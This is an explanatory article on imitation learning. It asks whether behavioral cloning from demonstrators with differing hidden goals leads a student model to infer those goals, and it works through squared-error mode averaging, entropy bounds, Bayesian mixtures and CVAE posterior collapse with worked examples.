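# Do demonstrations that pursue different goals make an imitator infer the goal?

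## What does an imitator see when demonstrations pursue different goals?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behavior. Engineers use it when showing the right behavior is easier than defining a score for it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists robotics, driving and text generation among the applications of imitation learning. The person or program that supplied the recordings is called the demonstrator, and the model that learns from them is called the student.

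Large collections of recordings usually include more than one demonstrator or task. A fleet of cars may record thousands of trips to as many addresses, but the camera footage doesn't show the addresses. At the same junction, one driver turns left and the next turns right, and nothing in the footage explains why. The drivers have different goals, meaning the outcomes they are trying to bring about. An imitator might learn to sort the drivers into groups, which is much easier than inferring where each one is heading. Even an imitator that can infer the destinations may be unable to drive to an address that appears in no recording.

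The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because a student that has learned goals as well as responses may pursue those goals in situations its training never covered. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) presents this as an advantage for robots, because a learned objective can stay useful after the environment changes, while a copied mapping from situations to actions may fail.

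### Behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. The observation is what the imitator receives at one moment, such as a camera image and the car's speed. The action is what the demonstrator did next, such as turning the wheel by some angle. A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, now usually a neural network, and an episode is one continuous run, such as a single trip. Training splits episodes into observation-action pairs and adjusts the network until its outputs match the recorded actions. The training data includes no reward and no explanation of the trip's purpose.

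"Match" usually means maximum likelihood. Given an observation o, the policy assigns a probability π(a | o) to each possible action a, and training looks for the network settings that make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In practice, training minimizes the average of −log π(a | o) over the recorded actions. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit for a recorded action that the policy gave probability ½, 2 bits for one it gave probability ¼, and zero for one it gave probability 1. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the usual choice is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, as *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) sets out. Minimizing squared error is equivalent to maximum likelihood under the strong assumption that the policy outputs a single bell curve of fixed width, with the network determining only its center.

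*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) states a second assumption, that the observation o fully explains the action a, so that a = E(o) for some function E. This is close enough to true for keeping to a lane, but false for a car approaching an intersection. The paper therefore replaces the function with a = E(o, h), where h is the driver's internal state, including the intended destination. This h is a latent variable, meaning that it influences the behavior but is absent from the data.

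*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) describes a mixed dataset as the product of a random process. Each episode starts with a randomly drawn situation and hidden code, and the code determines which of several policies acts until the episode ends. For example, a taxi passenger names an address and the driver heads there, while a recorder stores the video and the steering but not the address. Because the address stays fixed for the whole trip, the early part of the trip holds clues to the later part.

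### What squared error does with two good answers

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. Half the drivers steer 30 degrees left around it and half steer 30 degrees right. Count left as negative, and let the student always predict the angle m. Its average squared error is

½(m + 30)² + ½(m − 30)² = m² + 900,

which is smallest at m = 0. The best-scoring student drives straight into the obstacle. A student that always went left would stay safe and score 1,800, twice as badly. More recordings do not help, since the formula already assumes unlimited data. If 70% of the drivers go left, the optimum moves to 12 degrees left, which may well still end in a collision.

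Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, pointed out that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. Researchers now call the separate groups of valid actions modes, and an imitator trained to minimize squared error tends to choose an action between them. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, produced this failure on a surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two valid ways. Their regression policy averaged the two and succeeded in 0% of attempts.

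In practice, a network may settle on one mode and ignore the others instead of averaging them, which is safer but loses the variety. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, trained students on 34 routes through a simulated town and hid the planned route from the input. The student trained with squared error drove the same path in every repeated test from the same starting point.

Bishop's remedy was to have the network output a whole probability distribution, built from several bell curves. Diffusion policies, which are newer, start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action, so different noise can lead to a different mode. Machado and Antonelo compared a diffusion policy with a squared-error student on a pointing task where touching any of several toy shapes in an image counted as correct. The squared-error student's average distance from the nearest shape was 4.02,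 and the diffusion policy's was 0.68. The same kind of diffusion policy did not drive well on the hidden-route task, even though it varied its path. It covered an average of 52 units, compared with 125 for the squared-error student, at each one's best checkpoint.

A policy with two bell curves can put half its weight on each side of the obstacle. Cars running it would pass on the left half the time, each would steer sensibly, and their overall statistics would match the recordings. But a random number would choose the side, whereas in the recordings something about each driver did. Codevilla and colleagues object that such a formulation "misses the underlying causes of the behavior" and that a car built this way would wander the streets and make arbitrary decisions at intersections. Yet the policy does as well as it can on the measure used in training, because a student that sees only the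 picture of the obstacle cannot predict better than 50/50.

### Four reasons why drivers differ

Several explanations fit the obstacle recordings. The drivers who passed on the left may have been about to take an exit on that side, in which case the hidden cause is a goal.

Or perhaps everyone was going to the same place, but some people habitually pass on the left. Chen and colleagues give the example of tennis players, who all want to win but use different strategies, such as rushing the net or counter-punching. They model each demonstrator's objective as a shared task reward plus a weighted personal reward for a particular style. Here the hidden cause is the demonstrator's style, and for most purposes either style will do.

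A third explanation is that the right-hand side is full of potholes and the better drivers know to avoid it. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, likewise treat differences between demonstrators as differences in skill. All their demonstrators share a single optimal policy, and each has a personal probability that a recorded step came from it. In one set of experiments, that probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. On this account, an imitator has no reason to reproduce the variation and should instead find and copy the good steps.

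Lastly, some of the drivers may have known something that the camera missed. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a human driver who hears car horns, while the student's data are purely visual. The simplest example is in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021). One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. Over many rounds, the recordings show the expert opening each box equally often, although the expert's goal, manner and skill never change.

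*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses airline ticket pricing to distinguish two kinds of influence hidden from an imitator. The staff who set profit margins base their decisions partly on seasonal patterns and outside events that the dataset omits. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the recorded prices, but neither the staff, when they decide, nor the imitator knows those costs. The costs therefore act as noise, and an imitator that mistakes such noise for intention learns the wrong policy.

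The literature often groups these causes together. Li and colleagues use "latent factors" to cover skills, habits, levels of expertise and preferred strategies. The hidden state h in Codevilla and colleagues' work may include intentions, goals and prior knowledge, and Ortega and colleagues use a single variable for both the task's properties and the expert's intentions. This is mostly harmless for predicting the next action, since all four causes can produce the same even split. It becomes a problem when someone trains a student with an internal variable to capture the variation (a latent-variable policy), finds that the variable separates drivers who pass on the left from those who pass on the right, and concludes that the student has discovered what the drivers want. Closing the left side of the road would help distinguish a goal from a habit. A driver who needs to reach an exit on the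 left would pass on the right and then move back to the left, while a driver who usually passes on the left only out of habit would pass on the right and carry on.

### Receiving the goal and inferring it

One solution is to tell the student the goal. While Codevilla and colleagues collected data, the human driver pressed a button before each intersection to mark the intended turn, and the student received this command along with the image. They trained the student on two hours of driving in a simulated town and tested it on 50 trips of at least a kilometer in the same town. A student without commands reached the destination in 20% of trips, while the best version with commands reached it in 88%.

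The student without commands drove 5.76 km between infractions, against 2.34 km for the commanded one, but it had no way to know where to go. The researchers attribute its longer distance to its freedom to take the simpler route at each intersection. More surprisingly, a third student succeeded in only 24% of trips, even though it received at every moment an accurate arrow pointing to the destination. It tended to leave the road in an attempt to cut across. Information about the goal helped when it was close to specifying the next action, but hardly helped when the student had to convert a distant destination into a series of turns.

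A person supplied the label, so none of this is goal inference, which means estimating the goal from the behavior. Machado and Antonelo note that commands resolve the ambiguity only when they are available, and many recordings have none. Play data, which are recorded as people operate a robot out of curiosity, are not even divided into tasks.

A student without labels has to rely on the history, meaning the earlier observations and actions in the same episode. For example, a car that has just moved into the left lane is more likely to turn left. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) argues that, under suitable conditions, proper use of history can eventually make the hidden context predictable. Shao and colleagues give the student's best target in such a case as the average of what the demonstrator would do under each possible value of the hidden variable, weighted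 by that value's probability given the history. They show that, under their assumptions about noise, the data can determine this policy even though the hidden variables remain unidentifiable. Accurate prediction from history is therefore weak evidence that a student has recovered the actual cause.

### How much is there to infer?

Two quantities from information theory put a number on this. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely turns have 2 bits, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess right. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

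Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At the obstacle, the side a driver takes has an entropy of 1 bit. If the destination always determines the side, learning the destination removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If drivers pass on the side of their destination 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If drivers choose a side purely by habit, regardless of destination, the mutual information is zero.

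Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy, so where demonstrators rarely disagree, there is little for a hidden goal to explain. This is common. Datres and colleagues estimated the entropy of the mode by grouping the action sequences that follow similar observations. On an artificial task with two equally common modes, their method gave 0.998 bits, close to the true value of 1. The estimates were much lower on standard simulated robot benchmarks. At the longer of two planning horizons, they were 0.147 bits for a set of kitchen chores and 0.004 bits for pushing a T-shaped block. The estimate for the tissue-grasping recordings reached 0.76 bits.

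Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Much Ado About Noising* by studying trained imitators. Across 28 benchmarks, regression did about as well as policies that output a distribution, except on a few tasks that demand high precision. On three tasks, they sampled many actions at moments chosen for their ambiguity, and the actions formed a single cluster each time. Replacing the sampled action with the mean lowered success on the block-pushing task only from 0.97 to 0.95. They suspect that the observations are so detailed, and the demonstrations so few, that two demonstrations rarely pass through nearly the same observation and then diverge.

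These low figures are averages over whole datasets, and an average can hide a few moments when the right action depends on the goal. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, a 2023 paper, reports a test on real roads that included three stretches where a side road branches off. A regression model swerved toward the side road at a rate of 89%, and a network of Bishop's type at 33%. Yet safety drivers had to step in no less often with the second network over the whole route, because only a few intersections called for more than one steering hypothesis.

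## When does predicting the next action reward working out the goal?

Maximum-likelihood training rewards a student only for the probability it assigns to the demonstrator's action, so it rewards working out the goal only if that improves the student's predictions. If we know how the demonstrators behave, we can calculate the improvement in bits before training a network, by comparing a student that sees only the present moment with one that also remembers the episode so far.

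Let S be the current state as the student observes it, A the demonstrator's next action, G the demonstrator's goal and H the history. H is also the usual symbol for entropy, and it has that meaning here only when it stands in front of brackets.

### What memory can save

The conditional entropy H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, for someone who knows the state. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) gives the standard formula, which averages −log p(a | s) over all state-action pairs according to how often they occur, where p is the true probability of the action. A student with policy π pays the average of −log π(a | s) instead, so

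loss = H(A | S) + average of D(p ‖ π).

The term D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed when predicting with the probabilities π instead of the true probabilities p. It is zero if π and p are equal and positive otherwise. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses the same split to measure how far a trained network falls short of the best possible predictor.

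So a student that sees only the current state can never get below H(A | S), however much data it trains on. For a student that also sees the history, the same argument puts the floor at H(A | S, H). The difference between the floors is

H(A | S) − H(A | S, H) = I(A; H | S),

the mutual information between action and history given the state, or what the past reveals about the next action that the present view does not. It cannot be negative, so memory never makes the best attainable prediction of a recording worse. (It can do harm once the student acts for itself and its own actions enter the history.)

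### Why the goal sets a ceiling

If the goal G stays the same for the whole episode, and the demonstrator's action A depends only on the state S and the goal, apart from chance, then the history H adds no information about the action for someone who already knows the state and the goal, so I(A; H | S, G) = 0.

Now ask how much the history and the goal together reveal about the action. One can add up the answer in either order, goal first or history first, and the totals must match:

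I(A; G | S) + I(A; H | S, G) = I(A; H | S) + I(A; G | S, H).

The second term on the left is zero, so

I(A; H | S) = I(A; G | S) − I(A; G | S, H).

The last term is what a goal label would still add for a student that remembers everything. Since this term can't be negative, history can substitute for the label but saves at most I(A; G | S), the amount the label would save a student without memory.

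Working out the goal cannot help an imitator predict the next action when every goal calls for the same action. It can help only slightly on datasets like the block-pushing benchmark, where the recorded actions hardly vary.

The ceiling depends on the second assumption, which real behavior often violates. For example, a walker with no destination might, out of inertia, step to the same side as last time in 90% of cases. Remembering the last step would then save 0.53 bits per step, even though there is no goal to infer. A drop in loss after adding memory therefore doesn't measure goal inference. The algebra also holds when G is something other than a goal, such as a lasting habit.

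### The optimal predictor

Under the same assumptions, the predictor that reaches the floor is the weighted average that Shao and colleagues describe, with the goal as the hidden variable:

p(a | s, h) = Σ_g p(g | s, h) · π_g(a | s).

Here π_g is the policy of demonstrators whose goal is g, and p(g | s, h) is the posterior, the probability of that goal after the behavior so far. Bayes' rule supplies the weights. If episodes start in the same way whatever the goal,

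p(g | s, h) ∝ p(g) · π_g(a₁ | s₁) · π_g(a₂ | s₂) · …,

with one factor for each past action. A goal gains weight whenever the demonstrator does something that people with that goal do more often than others.

The environment's responses drop out of this product because they don't depend on the goal. A corridor floor, for example, behaves the same wherever the walker is heading. So only the demonstrator's actions provide evidence about the goal. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* writes the cloned policy in the same form but lets the hidden context also affect how the environment responds, so the imitator can infer the context from those responses as well as from the demonstrator's actions.

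Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive the mixture from the training loss. The loss depends only on the recorded sequence, not on the hidden variable behind it, so the student has to average over the possibilities, and only past experience can narrow them down. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove the corresponding result without assuming any particular type of network. Because the theorem is so general, it identifies the best function but does not establish whether a given network can represent or learn it.

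Over an episode of any length, the mixture's total log loss is on average at most log₂(1/p(g)) bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the goal g from the start. This bound is 3 bits for eight equally common goals and about 10 bits for a goal that one demonstrator in a thousand pursues.

An imitator's predictions can become correct even if its posterior over goals never settles on one. If two goals lead to identical behavior throughout the demonstrations, no amount of such data can distinguish them, and the imitator predicts just as well without choosing between them. Feder and Urbanke prove something similar for three families of artificial sequences, where even unlimited data can leave doubt about which family produced a sequence.

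### A corridor with two destinations

Demonstrators walk three steps down a corridor two tiles wide, then turn left or right at a junction. Half have a destination on the left and half on the right, and they always turn toward it. At each step, independently of the other steps, demonstrators with a destination on the left use the left tile 80% of the time, and those with one on the right use it 20% of the time. The current view never shows the tiles already crossed, even at the junction.

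At the junction, the state-only student always gets the same picture, and left and right turns follow equally often, so its prediction loss there is 1 bit.

The student with memory can do better. Left-goal walkers produce three left tiles in a row with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and right-goal walkers with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the posterior for the left goal after three left tiles is 0.512 / 0.520, or about 0.985. For any particular order of two left tiles and one right tile, the probabilities are 0.128 and 0.032, and the posterior is 0.8. Equivalently, each left tile multiplies the odds of the left goal by four and each right tile divides them by four, so a left and a right cancel.

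Three matching tiles occur in 52% of episodes, and then 0.115 bits of uncertainty about the turn remain. In the other 48% the tiles are split two to one and 0.722 bits remain. The average loss at the junction is

0.52 × 0.115 + 0.48 × 0.722 ≈ 0.41 bits,

so history saves 0.59 bits out of a possible 1. The tiles themselves are also actions that the student must predict, and memory helps there too:

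| Prediction | State only | State and history | Goal told |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tile | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Second tile | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Third tile | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Turn | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Whole episode | 4.00 | 3.17 | 2.17 |

The student with memory finishes 1 bit behind the student that received the goal. This gap equals the full uncertainty between two equally common goals, because the final turn always reveals which one applies. In a 100-tile corridor, the gap is still 1 bit, while the state-only student falls almost 29 bits behind. In long episodes where the behavior keeps revealing the goal, a student can get nearly all the predictive value of a goal label by inference.

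In terms of accuracy rather than bits, the state-only student guesses the turn correctly half the time, while a student that picks the side with more tiles is right in 89.6% of episodes. *Trapped by simplicity* restates a 1994 theorem of Feder and Merhav that relates the two measures. For a choice between two actions with a lowest possible error rate of λ, the conditional entropy lies between 2λ bits and the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability λ. In the corridor, λ is 0.104, so the limits are 0.21 and 0.48 bits, and the actual value is 0.41.

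Squared error still rewards inferring the goal, but the best student with memory still averages the demonstrators' actions, weighted by the posterior. If the turns are 90 degrees each way and the posterior is 80/20, it turns 54 degrees to the left, which neither kind of walker ever did. With three matching tiles it turns about 87 degrees, so inferring the goal reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

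### Where there is nothing to gain

Working out the goal from earlier behaviour doesn't help the student predict the next action if it can already see the goal or has been told it. Codevilla and colleagues' student, for instance, is given the turn as a command, so it doesn't need to infer the turn from the lane the car is in. Even without an explicit label, Ortega and colleagues note in *Shaking the foundations*, observations are often rich enough to identify the task. A robot that sees an open drawer with a cup beside it may not need to know what happened a minute ago to work out its task.

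The reward for inferring the goal also vanishes when demonstrators with different goals behave alike until the moment of choice. If the corridor's 80% and 20% become 50% each, no sequence of tiles changes the posterior. Knowing the label would still save a full bit at the junction, but remembering the tiles would save nothing. The prize-and-frog example is similar because the expert opens a box straight away, so no earlier action indicates which one it will be. Weak differences in earlier behaviour don't help much. With left tiles at 60% and 40% for the two groups, the saving at the junction drops from 0.59 bits to 0.08.

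A student without memory cannot use clues, however good they are, and a student with a short memory gets only part of their benefit. The corridor student's loss at the junction is 0.72 bits if it remembers only the last tile and 0.54 bits if it remembers the last two. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with networks that saw only a fixed window of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. On some tasks, widening the window to the length of the episode recovered almost all of the lost performance, while on others performance leveled off before that.

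Finally, the goal may change at every step. If each walker picked a new destination at random before each action, the earlier tiles would be evidence about destinations that no longer matter. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* considers only contexts that last for an episode, for a related reason. If a context keeps changing and shows in only one step, the student can't refine its estimate of it over time.

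Goals that change occasionally are an intermediate case, and training on fixed goals prepares a student poorly for them. Feder and Urbanke trained a network on sequences of zeros and ones in which the chance of a one was either 0.2 or 0.8 throughout, then tested it on sequences where the chance switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 64 symbols. An exact Bayesian predictor that assumes a constant chance needs roughly another 64 symbols before the new evidence outweighs the old. The network also adapted late, though somewhat sooner than the exact predictor. A student trained on the corridor walkers would likewise treat a change of goal, at first, as a series of odd steps toward the old goal.

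### Do trained networks reach the optimum?

Researchers have tested this mostly on artificial sequences, where they can compute the exact mixture and compare the network's predictions with it. This set-up is usually called memory-based meta-learning. Each training sequence has its own hidden variable, such as the bias of a coin, which the network is never shown. The network's weights stay fixed during the test, so it can adapt to a new sequence only through what it remembers of that sequence. Unlabeled demonstrations have the same structure, with the goal in place of the bias.

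Ortega, Wang and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a network that updates an internal memory after each input, to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. An ideal predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails so far. When they plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the one those counts would form, although they hadn't explicitly trained the network to count.

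Mikulik and colleagues compared LSTMs with exact Bayesian solutions on 14 tasks. Ten were prediction tasks with 20-step episodes, and four required choosing between two levers with unknown payoffs. After training, the networks' behavior was "virtually indistinguishable" from optimal, and separate training runs converged on the same behavior. In the examples shown, it also stayed close to optimal over 30 steps.

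The team then fitted a map from the memory states of one predictor to those of the other. The Bayesian predictor could reproduce the network's outputs well, but the reverse mapping sometimes failed. They attribute this to the network keeping distinctions it doesn't need. An ideal student of the corridor would treat left-left-right and right-left-left as the same evidence, but a trained network may store them differently and still predict the same turn. Training rewards correct outputs whether or not the memory contains such unneeded distinctions.

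Those hidden variables were biases, averages and payoffs. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) comes closer to goals. Its simulated agents each had a private reward and planned optimally to obtain it. An observer network received up to five complete past episodes of an agent, in randomly generated worlds, before predicting what the agent would do in another. The observer learned to infer the agents' goals, even when the next action was the only behavior it had to predict. But it had an advantage over a typical imitator because the agents made no planning mistakes and its input identified which past episodes belonged to the same agent.

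The type of network matters when the hidden variable is harder to follow. Agarwal and colleagues used tasks with so many possible hidden variables that a network could not have memorized them. In one, each sequence revealed a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time, and the correct prediction was to spread probability evenly over the outputs not yet used. In another, a hidden state changed from step to step with known probabilities. Transformers, which can use any earlier part of the sequence, matched the exact answers to within about 0.001 bits of entropy. LSTMs could accumulate evidence about something fixed but failed when the hidden state changed, and comparable networks without memory had errors orders of magnitude larger. So an architecture that can infer a constant goal may fail to track a demonstrator who moves from one subgoal to the next.

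In Feder and Urbanke's coin test, which is equivalent to the corridor's tile sequence, the coin's bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. They trained a two-layer transformer on 1.28 million sequences. Summed over 256 predictions, its loss exceeded that of the exact mixture by 0.0017 bits, about the size of the statistical error. The network had also learned that only two biases exist. On the same test sequences, its loss was 2.293 bits lower than that of an otherwise identical network trained on coins of every possible bias, close to the theoretical difference of 2.290 bits.

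The results were less tidy in a harder test, where the clues had to be decoded. Each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair of values, the two values evolved independently, and the table linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the best possible predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew all the hidden quantities. By the same measure, two-layer transformers were 0.143 and 0.134 bits higher, slightly worse than a formula that ignores the pairs. Four times as much training barely helped them, but eight-layer networks trained for that long got down to 0.040. Finding the pairs would have improved every network's predictions, but the two-layer ones missed most of that improvement.

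The number of different hidden variables in the training data also matters, because it affects which prior a network uses. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that transformers move between a mixture over only the tasks they trained on and a mixture over the wider distribution those tasks came from.

Feder and Urbanke caution that a matching loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. Whether good prediction requires representing a goal at all is a separate problem. A small average gap also does not show that a student has used the clues. If the corridor's junction comes up once in a recording of 1,000 actions, the 0.59 bits saved there average out to about 0.0006 bits per action. The eight-layer networks, which count as a success, were still about 0.002 bits per symbol above the optimum. A student could come that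 close on average while completely ignoring the walker's destination, so a test for inference should measure the loss at the junction itself.

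## When does a latent-variable imitator record what the demonstrator chose?

The students in the previous section had to infer the hidden cause of the behavior from the demonstrator's earlier actions. Many robot policies don't remember earlier actions. They can instead handle disagreement among demonstrators with an internal variable that represents whatever the observation leaves out. During training, the student infers the value of this variable from the recorded action itself.

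### The conditional variational autoencoder

A common design of this kind is the conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE. Its encoder receives the observation s and the recorded action a, and outputs a probability distribution over the code z, a short list of numbers. The prior is another distribution over z that doesn't depend on the action. It may vary with the observation or be the same bell curve for every observation. The decoder receives the observation and a value of z, and outputs an action. In robotics, this action is usually a chunk, a short sequence of movements that the decoder outputs all at once.

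Take one training step on the obstacle recordings, with a driver who passed on the left. The encoder receives the picture and the leftward steering, and outputs, say, a narrow bell curve around z = −2. The program draws a value from that curve and gives it to the decoder, which tries to reproduce the steering. Training adjusts the networks to lower

loss = reconstruction error + β · D(encoder ‖ prior),

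where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section and β sets the weight of the penalty.

When the student drives, there is no recorded action to encode, so the program draws z from the prior. If the prior gives equal weight to values near −2 and values near +2, half the cars pass on the left and half on the right. Without the penalty, the encoder could place its codes anywhere, and draws from the prior might land on values the decoder was not trained on.

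A CVAE therefore records the choice after it is made rather than inferring it beforehand. The policies that Datres and colleagues tested receive a single observation and no history, so nothing about the current driver can influence which z is drawn. At the obstacle, z is as arbitrary as the random number that picks a side in Bishop's network. A prior that also received the history could do better by favoring codes that fit the driver's behavior so far. *DreamFormer* (2026) describes Play-LMP, a method for learning from play data, as using the same architecture with a prior that receives the current state and a goal state.

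### What a recorded choice costs

Averaged over the data, the penalty splits into two parts:

average D(q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z | s)) = I(A; Z | S) + average D(q(z | s) ‖ p(z | s)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution and p is the prior. The first part, I(A; Z | S), is the information the code provides about the action beyond what the observation already provides. The distribution q(z | s) is the encoder's output averaged over all the actions that demonstrators took given observation s, and the second part measures how far this average is from the prior.

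Suppose the code has only two values, L and R, and the encoder always writes L for a driver who went left and R for one who went right. If half the drivers go each way and the prior is 50/50, the penalty is 1 bit per recording, all of it information. If the prior instead gave L a probability of 90%, the penalty would be 0.15 bits for a left pass and 3.32 for a right pass, or 1.74 on average. Of that average, 1 bit is information and 0.74 bits are mismatch between the prior and the codes actually used. A better prior can remove the mismatch, but only a less informative code can reduce the rest. An encoder that picks L or R by coin toss, whatever the driver did, has zero penalty under the 50/50 prior, but its code carries no information about which way the driver went.

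Datres and colleagues work out how much information the student needs. Let M be the mode that the demonstrator's action belongs to, K the number of modes in the situation, and ρ the probability that the decoder, given the code, produces an action outside that mode. If ρ is no worse than the error rate of uniform guessing, then

I(A; Z | S) ≥ H(M | S) − h(ρ) − ρ log(K − 1),

where h(ρ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. (If K and ρ vary between situations, the right-hand side is an average.)

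In the proof, the demonstrator's action determines the mode, the encoder turns the action into a code, and the decoder turns the code into a new action, which has its own mode. No step can add information about the original mode, so the code contains at least as much information about it as the decoded mode does. If the decoded mode differs from the original with probability ρ, Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty about the original to the sum of the last two terms.

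For K equally likely modes and no errors, the requirement is log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for two modes and 4 bits for sixteen. If errors in 10% of cases are acceptable, it drops to 0.53 bits for two modes and 3.14 bits for sixteen.

The penalty also imposes a ceiling. Let C be the loss of a student whose encoder simply copies the prior, so that its penalty is zero and its code is empty. The best student can't have a higher loss than this one. Since the reconstruction error is never negative, β times the penalty cannot exceed C either, and therefore

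I(A; Z | S) ≤ C / β.

Doubling β halves the ceiling, and once the ceiling is below what the modes require, even the best student can no longer distinguish them. In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the prior for every action and the decoder uses only the observation.

The last section's corridor shows when using a code lowers the total loss. The loss there was in bits, so at β = 1 a bit of code adds as much to the total as a bit of prediction error. A single code for the whole episode that records the walker's destination takes 1 bit. For a student without memory, this code cuts the prediction loss by 1.83 bits, from 4.00 to 2.17, so the total loss falls. For a student with memory, it cuts the prediction loss by exactly 1 bit, so the total is the same whether the student uses the code or ignores it. With any β above 1, a full record of the destination raises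 that student's total loss. Collapse may therefore be an optimal solution rather than a training failure when the decoder can already draw on the history.

### Tests with up to 16 modes

Datres and colleagues checked these limits on four artificial navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The student received one picture of the scene and had to predict a complete path of 60 steps. One task had two modes, another had four, and the other two had 16 each. In one of the 16-mode tasks, the demonstrators started at the same point and headed toward 16 different endpoints. In the other, they took 16 different routes to the same endpoint. A path counted as a success if it hit no obstacle, ended close to a valid endpoint and was not much shorter than the demonstrated paths.

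Regression averaged the paths and never succeeded on any task. A CVAE with β = 0.01 succeeded in 96% of attempts with two modes and 94% with four. With 16 modes, it succeeded in 48% of attempts for the endpoints and 47% for the routes, although its successful paths covered all the endpoints and 94% of the routes.

Only the demonstrators with different endpoints had different goals in the ordinary sense. Both cases require 4 bits according to the theory, and the CVAE did about equally well on both. A code that fully identifies the mode is therefore not evidence that the student has separated goals from ways of reaching them.

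The researchers also varied β on the two easier tasks. The table gives how much information the code held about the mode (converted to bits) and the success rate. A dash means they didn't run that value.

| β | Two modes: information | Two modes: success | Four modes: information | Four modes: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 76.6% | 2.00 | 91.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 96.5% | 1.83 | 93.8% |
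| 0.02 | – | – | 1.23 | 72.8% |
| 0.04 | – | – | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 90.1% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.31 | 0.16 | 17.4% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

The ceiling C/β rules out an error rate of 10% or lower once β exceeds 1.25 on the two-mode task and 0.365 on the four-mode task. No run above those limits reached that error rate, but the codes had already lost their information at much lower β. The four-mode code held none at β = 0.04, about a ninth of its limit. Keeping β below the limit therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find a good code.

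A closer estimate comes from asking what a working code saves. On the two-mode task, the run at β = 0.1 had a reconstruction error of 0.292, against 0.459 for a student without a code, and a divergence of 0.667 nats. The code breaks even at

β = (0.459 − 0.292) / 0.667 = 0.25.

The same calculation gives 0.0275 for the four-mode task. Both values fall in the gap where the information in the table drops. Datres and colleagues suggest using half the break-even value. They also note that a run has already failed if the divergence settles below the information that the modes require, and checking this needs no mode labels at test time.

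The drop can be sudden. On the four-mode task, the information in the code fell from 1.23 bits to zero when β doubled from 0.02 to 0.04. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes the onset of collapse as a phase transition, in which a solution whose code carries no information becomes stable once the decoder's assumed noise exceeds the variation in the data.

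Too weak a penalty causes a different problem. At β = 0.001, the two-mode code identified the side perfectly, but the student succeeded less often than at 0.01. The code's divergence from the prior was 3.8 bits, although the choice of side contains only 1 bit. The extra 2.8 bits must be some mixture of irrelevant detail about the path and mismatch with the prior, and the mismatch probably explains the lower success rate.

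### Penalizing only the mismatch

Only the information term penalizes a code for recording the choice, so one remedy is to drop that term and penalize only the mismatch. The encoder can then record the mode perfectly without penalty, as long as its codes, taken together, are distributed like the prior. InfoGAIL adds a reward for making the code recoverable from the behavior.

Datres and colleagues tried two versions of the mismatch-only penalty, and in both the encoder supplied more useful codes than the prior did. With codes from the encoder, the two versions averaged 69% and 72% valid paths over the four navigation tasks, compared with 65% for the ordinary CVAE. With codes from the prior, the only ones a student has when it acts, both versions fell to 57%, below the CVAE's 61%.

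The gap can be much larger when valid actions depend on the situation. In a benchmark where the policy pushes a T-shaped block to a target, the score is the final overlap between the block and the target, from 0 to 1. One mismatch-only policy with a fixed bell-curve prior scored 0.0004 from images. It scored 0.44 when the prior could vary with the observation, and 0.75 when training also matched codes to their situations. The encoder and decoder reconstructed the demonstrated actions about equally well in all three cases.

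### The unused code in ACT

Datres and colleagues apply their analysis to Action Chunking Transformers (ACT), a widely used method for learning robot manipulation. ACT contains a CVAE with a default β of 10, and they conclude that ACT probably produces single-mode policies.

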